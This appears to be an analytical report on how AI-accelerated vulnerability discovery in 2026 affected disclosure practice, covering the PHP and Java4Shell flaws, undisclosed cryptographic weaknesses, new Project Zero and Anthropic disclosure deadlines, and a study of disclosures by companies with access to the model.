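OpenAI asked for advice on several problems it hadn't solved, including how long to keep a flaw secret and how to fix software versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators who have lost administrative access to systems they own or manage should be allowed to use a vulnerability to get back in and patch them. It imagines that constant scanning of the whole internet could eventually either alert the owners of vulnerable sites or patch the systems automatically. Automatic patching could reach some of the machines that nobody maintains, but if a patch broke one,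 there might be nobody to repair it.

### Java: the same firm, four weeks later

Calif announced its next big find on November 17, a flaw in OpenJDK, the most popular software for running Java programs. The flaw is called Java4Shell, or CVE-2026-114938. Calif says it chose Java because the PHP announcement had shown that many people didn't know what PHP was.

OpenJDK has a fast routine for decoding Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Badly formed input could make the routine overwrite nearby memory. Java is supposed to prevent such errors, but developers wrote parts of Java itself in lower-level languages that don't. According to Calif's *Java4Shell*, Calif researcher Quang Luong used AI to find the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 in model costs.

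Without logging in, Calif took control of six widely used programs, including the project tracker Jira and the login system Keycloak. No single exploit works against every program, so an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each one. Calif says after its team worked out the general methods, AI did most of that adaptation almost on its own.

The flaw was under embargo, but people knew something was coming. Condon says that its existence "leaked" mainly because of advance teasing, and that such announcements look more like marketing than an honest assessment of risk. Calif's announcement came with a catchy name, a poster and a demonstration video. CERT/CC's advice not to tease applies here, although the hint, "Java", was much vaguer than the name of a small library. Luong's hour of work suggests that other skilled people might have found the flaw if they had known where to start.

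It is less clear who received an early warning about the Java flaw than it was with PHP. Fixes for Java itself were out on November 17, and the next day Azul, which distributes Java, told users how to patch (Petroshenko, 2026, *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)*). But many other products contain their own copy of Java, and *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 19 that Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes. If those companies had a head start, it wasn't long enough. OpenAI's second and fourth stages are meant to prevent this kind of gap.

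By then, three security companies had seen attackers probing for the flaw or trying to exploit it, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation on November 30. The flaw affected only newer versions of Java on recent Intel and AMD server chips. Standard versions of Java 8 and 11 were safe. In the PHP case, by contrast, the oldest systems were the hardest to protect.

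Condon objected mainly to the time and effort the alarm took up. Thousands of organizations began an emergency response to a flaw that was critical on the newest severity scale, high on the older one, and hard to exploit in practice. A serious flaw in the programming language Ruby became public the same week. An organization that stops other work for each announcement will have less time for the next flaw, which could be easier to exploit.

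The Java release went better than the PHP one in an important way. According to Condon, only the existence of the Java flaw leaked, whereas PHP's attackers could study a recording of the exploit and then the fix itself. The teasing and the unready vendors suggest that the people involved had learned only some of October's lessons.

### Encryption: a flaw with no vendor

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models in recent months. The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms and are withholding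 their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

A cryptographic algorithm is a published mathematical procedure. Many companies and open-source projects write their own software for the common ones, and manufacturers build them into phones, bank cards, cars and industrial equipment. If one program implements an algorithm wrongly, its developers can correct it, and the new version will still work with everyone else's. A weakness in the algorithm itself affects every correct implementation, so no single vendor can fix it and people have to switch to a different algorithm.

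The replacement takes a long time because both ends of a connection need to support the new algorithm. Suppose a bank adds the new algorithm to its servers. Some customers still have phones that support only the old one, so the bank must either cut them off or keep accepting it. If the bank keeps it, an attacker may be able to make newer phones use it too. Some devices can't switch algorithms at all. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure later.

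An update also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they have the means. A PHP patch protects a server once it is installed, but a published attack on a common encryption algorithm could expose years of recorded messages. This is a good reason to withhold the attack method for longer than the 90 days that finders often allow for software.

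The replacements, called "post-quantum" algorithms, already exist. They were designed to resist future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The statement says they rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Under an executive order from June, US agencies have until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

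### A week of warnings

The public heard about the findings in a confusing order. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Independent experts said the attack wasn't practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

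Two days later, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. It cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, without saying what they were. Because the NSA didn't make clear that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's result, many people could reasonably have thought that the government was telling them to hurry toward algorithms that Anthropic had just weakened.

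*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the accompanying guidance, which told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government doesn't approve, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not say that anyone had broken these methods. For systems that couldn't be upgraded yet, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure.

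The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement the same day that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for a faster switch.

On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared up part of the confusion by saying that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Britain kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse warned organizations not to treat it as optional. About 70% of British internet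 traffic already has post-quantum protection.

On the same day, NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum algorithms. It too urged organizations to move faster.

Calls for urgency and calm can both be right, because switching to new encryption takes years and has to start well before the danger arrives. But people couldn't judge how quickly to act without knowing which algorithms were weak, or by how much. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that common encryption was completely broken and that banks might be vulnerable within days, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

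Some people who had been briefed added to the alarm. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as confirming a briefing about something that was "a big deal". Prince also told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most widely used families of algorithms, needed to move. Readers couldn't tell whether he was revealing which algorithms were affected or only listing what any post-quantum switch replaces. Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. The joint statement on December 5 was partly meant to calm people.

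### Who should hear first?

Finders normally report a flaw first to whoever can write the fix. For PHP, that was the maintainers, and governments joined only in the third stage. Nobody could write a fix for the encryption weaknesses, so Anthropic and OpenAI went to the government, which could push thousands of organizations to switch encryption methods.

Telling the US government first has a drawback, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and could exploit a weakness that it should warn people about. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process is biased. Other countries also depended on what the US government chose to share. Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels. When asked who had made it and why the details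 were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA.

Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. Events that week support at least the first proposal. Outside experts could read Anthropic's lattice research and explain that it wasn't a practical danger. They couldn't be as definite about the secret findings, so rumours spread. But any briefed expert could reveal something by accident, as Calif did with its video. Telling a small group how severe the weaknesses are, without revealing the method, might be enough for a credible public assessment.

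Secrecy may also be less effective than it looks. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, though it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory could too. Outsiders can't estimate how soon, because the companies haven't said how far apart their discoveries were. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs".

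The methods behind the encryption findings have apparently stayed secret so far. The PHP embargo also held for more than two months, failing only after many organizations had the fix and were waiting for the release date. A switch to new encryption algorithms has no such date, and the people who know the method may have to keep it secret for years while everyone else makes the change.

For PHP and Java, the difficulty of building a reliable exploit may have protected users more than secrecy did. People who had seen Calif's PHP video hadn't produced a working exploit by the evening before the release, and attackers had at best limited success with the Java flaw in its first two weeks. But Calif, using AI, wrote its first Java exploit in only two hours.

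## What deadlines should replace 90 days?

Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, two of the most prominent finders of software flaws, announced moves away from 90-day disclosure deadlines on November 13 and 16, 2026, respectively. Both are moving toward 30 days, but they disagree about how quickly to get there, whether vendors can ask for more time, and whether secrecy is still useful once a fix is out.

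### The two policies

Under its "Full X" rule, Project Zero publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. Project Zero's policy page sets X at 90 for now. Anthropic is making one larger cut to its deadline, which depends on how severe the flaw is.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Days from report to publication | 90 now, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, if reported from January 1, 2027 (previously 90 for all) |
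| After a fix | No extra time for installation | Full technical details 30 days after the fix (previously 45) |
| Vendor needs longer | No grace period | 14 more days on request, if the vendor is making progress |
| Vendor doesn't reply | Same date | Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days (previously 30) |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more possible |

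Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes the extensions and describes all of its dates as targets. Project Zero treats its dates as fixed, with very few exceptions.

Silvanovich gives two reasons for ending the 30 days users once had to install a patch. First, AI now lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero assumes they need no time at all, which Silvanovich calls a reasonable but imperfect model. Waiting after the patch could then give users "a false sense of secrecy". Second, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. With a fixed date, nobody has to agree on a grace period or on whether a flaw counts as fixed, and both sides can automate the process. The team will still tell vendors when a fix doesn't work,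 but this won't change the publication date.

Anthropic kept a waiting period and set it at 30 days, the length Project Zero had just abandoned. Anthropic says it shortened its deadlines mainly because other people are rediscovering its findings more often. It also says that models can now help write the fixes.

The change will produce odd results around New Year. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw on December 31, 2026, the deadline is March 31, but reporting it a day later moves the deadline up to January 31.

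Neither policy limits how long a finder can wait before reporting a flaw, so a flaw can stay secret and unfixed for much longer than 30 days. In early November, Anthropic still had thousands of confirmed flaws to report, and an attacker could find any of them.

### One flaw under the old and new rules

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw on March 1, 2027. The table shows when the full details would become public if the vendor releases a fix on day 20 (March 21) and if it never releases one.

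| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old ("90+30") | April 20 (day 50) | May 30 (day 90) |
| Project Zero, new | April 30 (day 60) | April 30 (day 60) |
| Anthropic, old | May 5 (day 65) | May 30 (day 90) |
| Anthropic, new | April 20 (day 50) | March 31 (day 30) |

May 30 is a Sunday, and the following Monday is a US public holiday. Google moves deadlines that fall on weekends or holidays to the next working day, so Project Zero's old deadline would have moved to June 1. An extension from Anthropic would move its new deadline for the unfixed flaw to April 14.

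Anthropic's dates for the fixed flaw depend on how its policy is read. Anthropic promises details after 30 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but it also promises to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two promises are consistent if Anthropic announces the flaw on about March 21 and explains it fully on April 20. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* pointed out the same problem in the old version of the policy, and the November revision changed the numbers without resolving it.

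Under Project Zero's new rule, a vendor that fixes a flaw faster gives its users more time to install the fix before publication. With a 60-day deadline, a fix on day 20 leaves 40 days for installation, while a fix on day 55 leaves five. The old rule gave users 30 days after any fix that met the deadline, so finishing early only brought publication forward. A fix on day 20 therefore leaves ten more days than it did under the old rule. That advantage disappears in 2028, when a fix on day 20 will leave only ten days.

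Anthropic's rule mainly rewards meeting the deadline. If the vendor fixes the flaw on day 29, the full details stay secret until day 59. If it takes until day 31 and has no extension, the details are already public. Users get the same amount of time to install the patch before the details come out whether the vendor finishes on day 10 or day 29. Anthropic will therefore publish before Project Zero in both cases in the table, by ten days if the vendor is quick and by 30 if it never fixes the flaw.

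The fixed disclosure date in Project Zero's 2020 trial didn't noticeably speed up patches. If vendors speed up this time, the shorter deadline will probably be a bigger reason than the fixed date. In 2021, Willis considered a 60-day deadline plus 30 days for users to install the patch, but thought it would be too abrupt. The 60-day rule that starts in February is stricter because it has no installation period.

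### The cost of publishing sooner

A shorter deadline puts more pressure on vendors and lets users learn about flaws sooner, but finders will publish more flaws before anyone has fixed them.

Project Zero's figures give a rough idea of how many flaws a shorter deadline would leave unpatched at publication. Between February 2015 and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws under its 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 unpatched. If there had been no grace period and vendors had worked at the same pace, it would have published 298 unpatched flaws, or 15% instead of 3%. Some of those vendors could probably have finished sooner if they had needed to. The share would be higher still at 60 or 30 days, but the totals don't show how much higher.

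Shorter deadlines also weaken Project Zero's old defense of publishing unfixed flaws, which relied on there being few of them and on the work needed to turn a report into an attack. More flaws could now be published before they are fixed, and AI has made that work easier. The argument for a 30-day deadline therefore has to be that keeping flaws secret is dangerous.

An invented example shows how much depends on that danger. Suppose a vendor with a 90-day deadline would fix a flaw on day 60. With a 30-day deadline, it would hurry and finish either on day 30 or ten days late. Assume that once an unfixed flaw is public, attacks have a 2% chance of starting each day. The table gives the chance that attacks start before the fix comes out.

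| Daily chance of attacks while the flaw is secret | 90-day deadline, fixed on day 60 | 30-day deadline, fixed on day 40 | 30-day deadline, fixed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| 1% | 45% | 40% | 26% |

If attackers rarely find secret flaws, the shorter deadline helps only when the vendor meets it or nearly does, and a ten-day delay more than triples the risk. If attackers often find them, the shorter deadline helps even when the vendor is late. Nobody has measured either daily chance, and both must vary greatly from flaw to flaw. Neither policy distinguishes between a flaw that every model finds on the first try, which belongs in the bottom row, and one that took thousands of runs to find, which may belong in the top row.

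The PHP flaws show how quickly a flaw can move from one row to the other. Dan Lorenc runs Chainguard, the company that released PHP's fix early. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) reports that he told The Register his team had found the same flaws overnight with a leading AI model, after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, concludes that for skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure. This is a problem for Project Zero, which still names the vendor and product within about a week of each report. After that, the flaw may not stay secret for 60 days, or even for 30.

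### Will finders keep to the new deadlines?

A deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the finder actually publishes. Anthropic was slow to publish under its old policy. In June, Garrity found ten reports past the 90-day deadline but still unpublished, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had unpublished high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days old. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, after which it plans to publish the reports on its dashboard.

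The backlog could be large. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by May 22, and by November 2 it knew of patches for only 629 of all the findings it had reported by then, according to its dashboard. So at least 967 had gone more than five months without a known patch. Some were probably duplicates, false alarms or bugs that maintainers had decided not to fix, and Anthropic plans to publish only the serious ones. Even if it published only a few hundred, that would be more unfixed flaws than Project Zero published in eleven years.

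The new deadlines also apply to fewer findings than they seem to, because they exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as the results from OSS Scanner. Most of the reports Anthropic had sent by November went out without an outside check. If nobody at Anthropic had reviewed those either, the new deadlines would have covered little more than a third of all the reports.

### Objections from vendors and maintainers

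Before settling on its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors it sends the most reports to. They worried most that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to attack while vendors were still improving their processes. Project Zero accepted that argument and is phasing in the change, because it thinks secrecy still has some value in the short term.

The vendors also feared that engineers would fix flaws that had a short deadline before more severe flaws that had none. The concern is reasonable because some vendors already put Project Zero's reports first. It would matter less if every finder adopted the same deadline, but then no report would get priority and vendors would have less time for all of them.

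Their third concern was that vendors who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. The two volunteers who maintain the image library can finish eight reports a week, or about 34 in 30 days. If they take reports in order, any report that arrives with more than 34 ahead of it will miss a 30-day deadline. They could handle the most serious flaws first, but the deadline wouldn't help them finish the rest.

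Deadlines also have less power over unpaid maintainers than over companies, which may lose customers if they miss one. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, written two weeks before the new policies came out, Bressers (2026) reminds maintainers that open-source licenses offer software "as is" and that they don't owe strangers a fix by any date. Bressers objects less to publication than to the work of keeping flaws secret. While a flaw is under embargo, maintainers can't put the fix in their public code, run their usual automated tests on it or ask the community to review it. They also have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets one of these steps.

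Some maintainers would rather have no secrecy at all for many flaws. In October curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws directly in its public bug tracker. Bressers wants other projects to do something similar, while admitting that it will cause new problems and that the idea may look like a mistake later. Project Zero's rules allow this, because the team publishes early whenever a vendor asks it to.

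Curl's approach conflicts with Silvanovich's view that severity shouldn't decide when to publish. But severity affects how much harm attackers can do with a flaw, and curl weighs that harm against its maintainers' time. Project Zero also says it reports only flaws with a substantial impact, so it handles few minor ones. Anthropic reports many more kinds of flaws, so it has more reason to treat minor and serious ones differently. When Anthropic disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it usually accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" instead of "high" gets 15 more days.

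In late October, Fox (2026) defended coordination on behalf of the Linux company Red Hat, arguing in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that people run and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. Experts still have to confirm each flaw, judge its real impact and write a reliable fix, and distributors and operators need clear information and enough time to protect their users.

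That argument supports allowing time before a fix comes out, but it doesn't require a delay afterward. Under Red Hat's own embargo rules, the fix and the details of the flaw come out together on an agreed date. If information about the flaw leaks before then, Red Hat tells its customers immediately. On this point, its practice is closer to Project Zero's new rule than to Anthropic's.

Security companies also use the time before a release to prepare protections for their customers. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes how staff at the security company Semgrep learned of a serious flaw less than a day before its announcement. They added protections to their product and wrote notices to customers. Then another company published its own account about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Semgrep's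 experience is a good argument for keeping agreements, but it supports only a day or so of secrecy once the fix is nearly ready. It is little help in deciding whether 90 days is better than 30.

The evidence for withholding details after a fix is weaker. Moussouris recalls a 2008 flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into internet addresses. Its finder, Dan Kaminsky, begged other researchers not to speculate about it in public until people had installed the patches, which were hard to interpret. A security firm accidentally published the details 13 days later. A 30-day wait is even harder to maintain when a model can read the patch, especially for open-source software, where anyone can see which lines changed. The wait may still protect people from less capable attackers by denying them a finished explanation.

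Thirty days looks reasonable for a browser maker or a cloud company, which has paid security staff and can update most users automatically. Google took only days to fix the three Chrome flaws that OpenAI reported. A 30-day deadline is much harder to justify for volunteer projects, because it can change which flaw they work on first but doesn't give them more people to review the fix. Yet Anthropic, which has sent reports to 680 open-source projects, is moving to 30-day deadlines one year before Project Zero, which developed its schedule with the vendors it deals with most often.

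Anthropic has tried to reduce the strain. It sends a suggested patch when it can, and it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large number of findings. It also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. The agreed pace probably matters most, because a project that receives only as many reports as it can handle has a real chance of meeting the deadline. No deadline applies to the remaining flaws while Anthropic holds them.

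### Infrastructure, standards and flaws under attack

Some fixes can't reach users in 30 days whatever the vendor does. A power company may be able to restart a control system only during planned maintenance. If the flaw is in a technical standard, its maintainers have to agree on a change before vendors can add it to their products. For both kinds of flaw, Anthropic promises to work out a schedule with the vendor. When the same flaw affects many projects, it also aims to warn all of them before publishing.

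Project Zero has no separate rule for these cases. It can make an exception, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, if publication would probably cause harm on a very large scale and a delay would help prevent it. Silvanovich encourages every vendor, including hardware makers, to plan for the sudden publication of a serious flaw, since attackers may find it first. The plan might include switching off the faulty feature temporarily.

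Anthropic's approach is better for operators who can't update quickly, but it weakens the deadline because a vendor can argue that its product is a special case. Project Zero's approach is more predictable but would cause more damage if the team misjudged a case.

Flaws already under attack get much less time. Google allows seven days because attackers break into more devices or accounts every day. It admits that a week may be too short for some vendors to update their products, but considers it long enough to tell users how to protect themselves, for example by turning off a service or restricting access to it. After that, Google supports publishing the details even without a patch, since secrecy then helps attackers more than users. Anthropic also aims for a patch or workaround within seven days, and may allow seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time.

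### Deadlines set by law

Project Zero and Anthropic can't compel anyone to fix a flaw. They can only publish it. Some governments have set legally binding deadlines, but those apply to different steps of the process.

Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are using. After learning of the attacks, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The act doesn't require the manufacturer to publish the technical details.

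These duties don't apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited. If Project Zero published an unfixed flaw on day 60 and attackers began using it, the 24 hours would start when the manufacturer learned of the attacks. The act will also require manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay" from December 2027, but it doesn't set a number of days.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets deadlines for installing fixes on the federal government's systems. On June 10, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with high-risk flaws quickly and put off less dangerous ones. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, combines and updates two earlier sets of rules. According to Inside Privacy, CISA described it as partly a response to AI, which has increased the number of known flaws and left less time to fix them.

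An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. The deadline is three days, 14 days, 60 days or the agency's next system upgrade. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) explains that the three-day limit applies when the system is exposed, attackers are already using the flaw, and the attack either can be automated or gives full control. Weekends count toward the three days. CISA previously set a separate deadline for each flaw under attack, usually 14 to 21 days away.

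Agencies have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, chose the same date for its matching rules.

CISA had already set a very short deadline for the PHP flaws. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 27 that agencies had until October 29, eight days after the fixes came out. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

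Three days is enough only if a fix or workaround already exists. If a finder publishes a flaw before the vendor has a fix or workaround, and attackers start using it, an agency may have to turn off the affected system or take it off the internet. CISA's order allows both. For a benefits website or a hospital's appointment system, either step would mean an outage until the vendor finishes the patch.

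## Have attackers or defenders gained more so far?

Defenders seem to have gained more so far from the surge in disclosures in 2026, which gave users fixes but also showed attackers where to look. Large companies with early access to Mythos Preview published and fixed far more flaws than before, with no clear increase in attacks on their products. Across all software, attackers used more new flaws than in 2025, but the number of flaws grew faster. Attackers have also started finding flaws with AI, and much of the harm from that may not have appeared yet.

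### What changed at the Glasswing companies

The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk then matched each flaw to the companies whose products it affects, and took the dates of known attacks from CISA and VulnCheck catalogs.

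Mosk compared two groups of companies over the six months before and after Glasswing's launch in April. One was the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The other was 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout.

Suppose a US company goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90 while a Chinese company goes from 10 to 15. The first has tripled and the second has grown by half, so the US company has grown by an extra factor of two (3 ÷ 1.5). Mosk's method would attribute that extra factor to the model, on the assumption that both companies would otherwise have grown at the same rate. To apply the idea to all 280 companies at once, Mosk estimates

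log(1 + disclosures) = company's usual level + general level that month + β × access

where access is 1 for a company that has the model and 0 for one that doesn't. The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2. Companies with access therefore published about 120% more flaws than the comparison predicts, or 36 more a month for a company that used to publish 29.

Disclosures of flaws with above-median potential for damage rose about two and a half times, so the additional flaws weren't mostly minor. Disclosures of memory errors roughly doubled, as did those of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which means the companies weren't just publishing old reports.

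Mythos Preview probably caused only part of the increase, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already come out in February. Mosk finds that disclosures rose by about 57% from February and by a further 63% from April. But launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so it may also explain some of the earlier rise.

The credits for each flaw support the same conclusion. The companies' own teams found about 4 published flaws per company each month before they had access and 32 afterwards, but that increase accounts for only about a third of the growth. Reports from outsiders tripled. A few of those outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but most presumably used public models or older methods.

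### Are Chinese companies a fair comparison?

Chinese companies are a useful comparison because none could get the model, and many make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. If China had tightened its secrecy rules after April, the US companies would have looked better for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and outside organizations also published more flaws in Chinese products. Mosk also tested a pretend launch date a year earlier and found no effect.

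The two groups are still very different. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than 40% of the Chinese flaws in the main comparison. The average Chinese company published less than one flaw a month. Limiting the Chinese group to the 27 technology companies that Mosk identified by name lowers the estimated increase from 120% to about 90%. Adding Russian companies, which Anthropic also excludes, makes no difference because the nine in the study published only ten flaws all year.

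Mosk also compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. Relative to this group, the Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for any rise is borderline. The comparison stops in May because Anthropic didn't name the organizations that joined Glasswing in June. The rise was smaller in April and May than in later months, which partly explains why this estimate is lower. Some of the 26 may also have had the model from the start, since Anthropic didn't name about 40 of the organizations it admitted in April.

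Companies outside the original group later had a surge too. Oracle's count rose from about 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 a month between June and September. Oracle may have joined Glasswing by then or used another developer's model. The evidence that Glasswing companies pulled ahead in the spring is fairly good, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the comparison.

### Did repairs keep up?

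Mosk measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Compared with other vendors, the Glasswing companies did not slow down and may have become faster. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for the Glasswing companies' flaws.

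These results leave out reported flaws that were still unfixed in late October, so if AI findings had delayed some repairs for many months, the results would miss part of that delay. They also leave out flaws that the companies had found but not yet published, as Mosk acknowledges. The extra disclosures add up to about 470 a month across the 13 companies, while Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month.

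Before the launch, the Glasswing companies had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. A company that keeps up that pace will miss most 30-day deadlines.

### Where did outside researchers go?

Outside researchers who look for flaws in companies' software, often for bounties, now had to compete with internal teams that had a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who hadn't worked on that code. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were just as likely as before to report something in a given month.

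If competition caused this shift, companies without the model also benefited, because more skilled people were searching their code. But the shift was small. The 981 researchers who did most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code each reported about one flaw there a year, so a 57% drop means about one fewer every two years. Their reports were also declining during 2025, before the launch, perhaps partly because people chosen for what they achieved in one year tend to have a more ordinary record later.

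Outsiders as a whole kept finding flaws at the Glasswing companies. Researchers with no credits in 2024 found four times as many there as before, and flaws credited to at least one researcher from the 2024 group roughly doubled. The 57% therefore reflects that the specialists lost ground to other researchers, many of whom were probably using AI.

### Why did a smaller share of flaws come under attack?

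Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese companies. The number of flaws that attackers used did not clearly change. It stayed at about 6.5 a month across the 13 companies, counting flaws attacked within three months of publication. Mosk elsewhere gives a rate that implies only about three a month, but 6.5 fits the study's totals.

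The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall just because more flaws are published. Suppose attackers use 14 out of 1,000 published flaws. If vendors then publish 2,200 and attackers still use 14, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.64%. That is a drop of 0.76 points, most of the 0.9-point drop that Mosk measured.

Mosk agrees that the larger total explains the drop. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor published them. Vendors often learn of such flaws because someone notices an attack, whereas a model finds flaws by searching code. Adding thousands of flaws found by searching will almost automatically lower the share of flaws exploited as zero-days.

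The steady number of attacks is better evidence that the extra disclosures did little harm. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones, according to a scoring system that predicts how likely attackers are to use each flaw, and demonstration exploits became public for about two thirds more flaws than before. But attackers seem to have ignored most of the additional flaws, perhaps because they have limited time and choose the most profitable targets.

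But this finding comes from the comparison with the 26 large companies, which includes only two months of disclosures after the launch. Given Mosk's standard errors, the number of flaws attacked within three months could have fallen by as much as two thirds or risen by nearly 40%. Mosk concludes that the data rule out a doubling, but they don't rule one out for attacks within one month.

The Chinese companies are a weak comparison group for measuring attacks. In the main comparison, attackers used only eight of their flaws within three months of publication, against 59 at the Glasswing companies. One reason is that people notice attacks on Chinese products late. The first evidence of an attack appears a median of 175 days after publication, while for Glasswing companies it typically exists on the day of publication. The fall in the share is statistically clear after one month but not three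 when measured against the Chinese companies, and after three months but not one when measured against the 26. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

### Fixes that nobody installs

Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them, so the data would record a flaw as fixed even if some servers were still exposed. For example, a vendor might use AI to find an unknown flaw in 1,000 servers and release a fix, which the owners of 800 install within a month. Those 800 servers are safer than before. The other 200 are probably in more danger than if nobody had looked for the flaw, because attackers can now study the fix.

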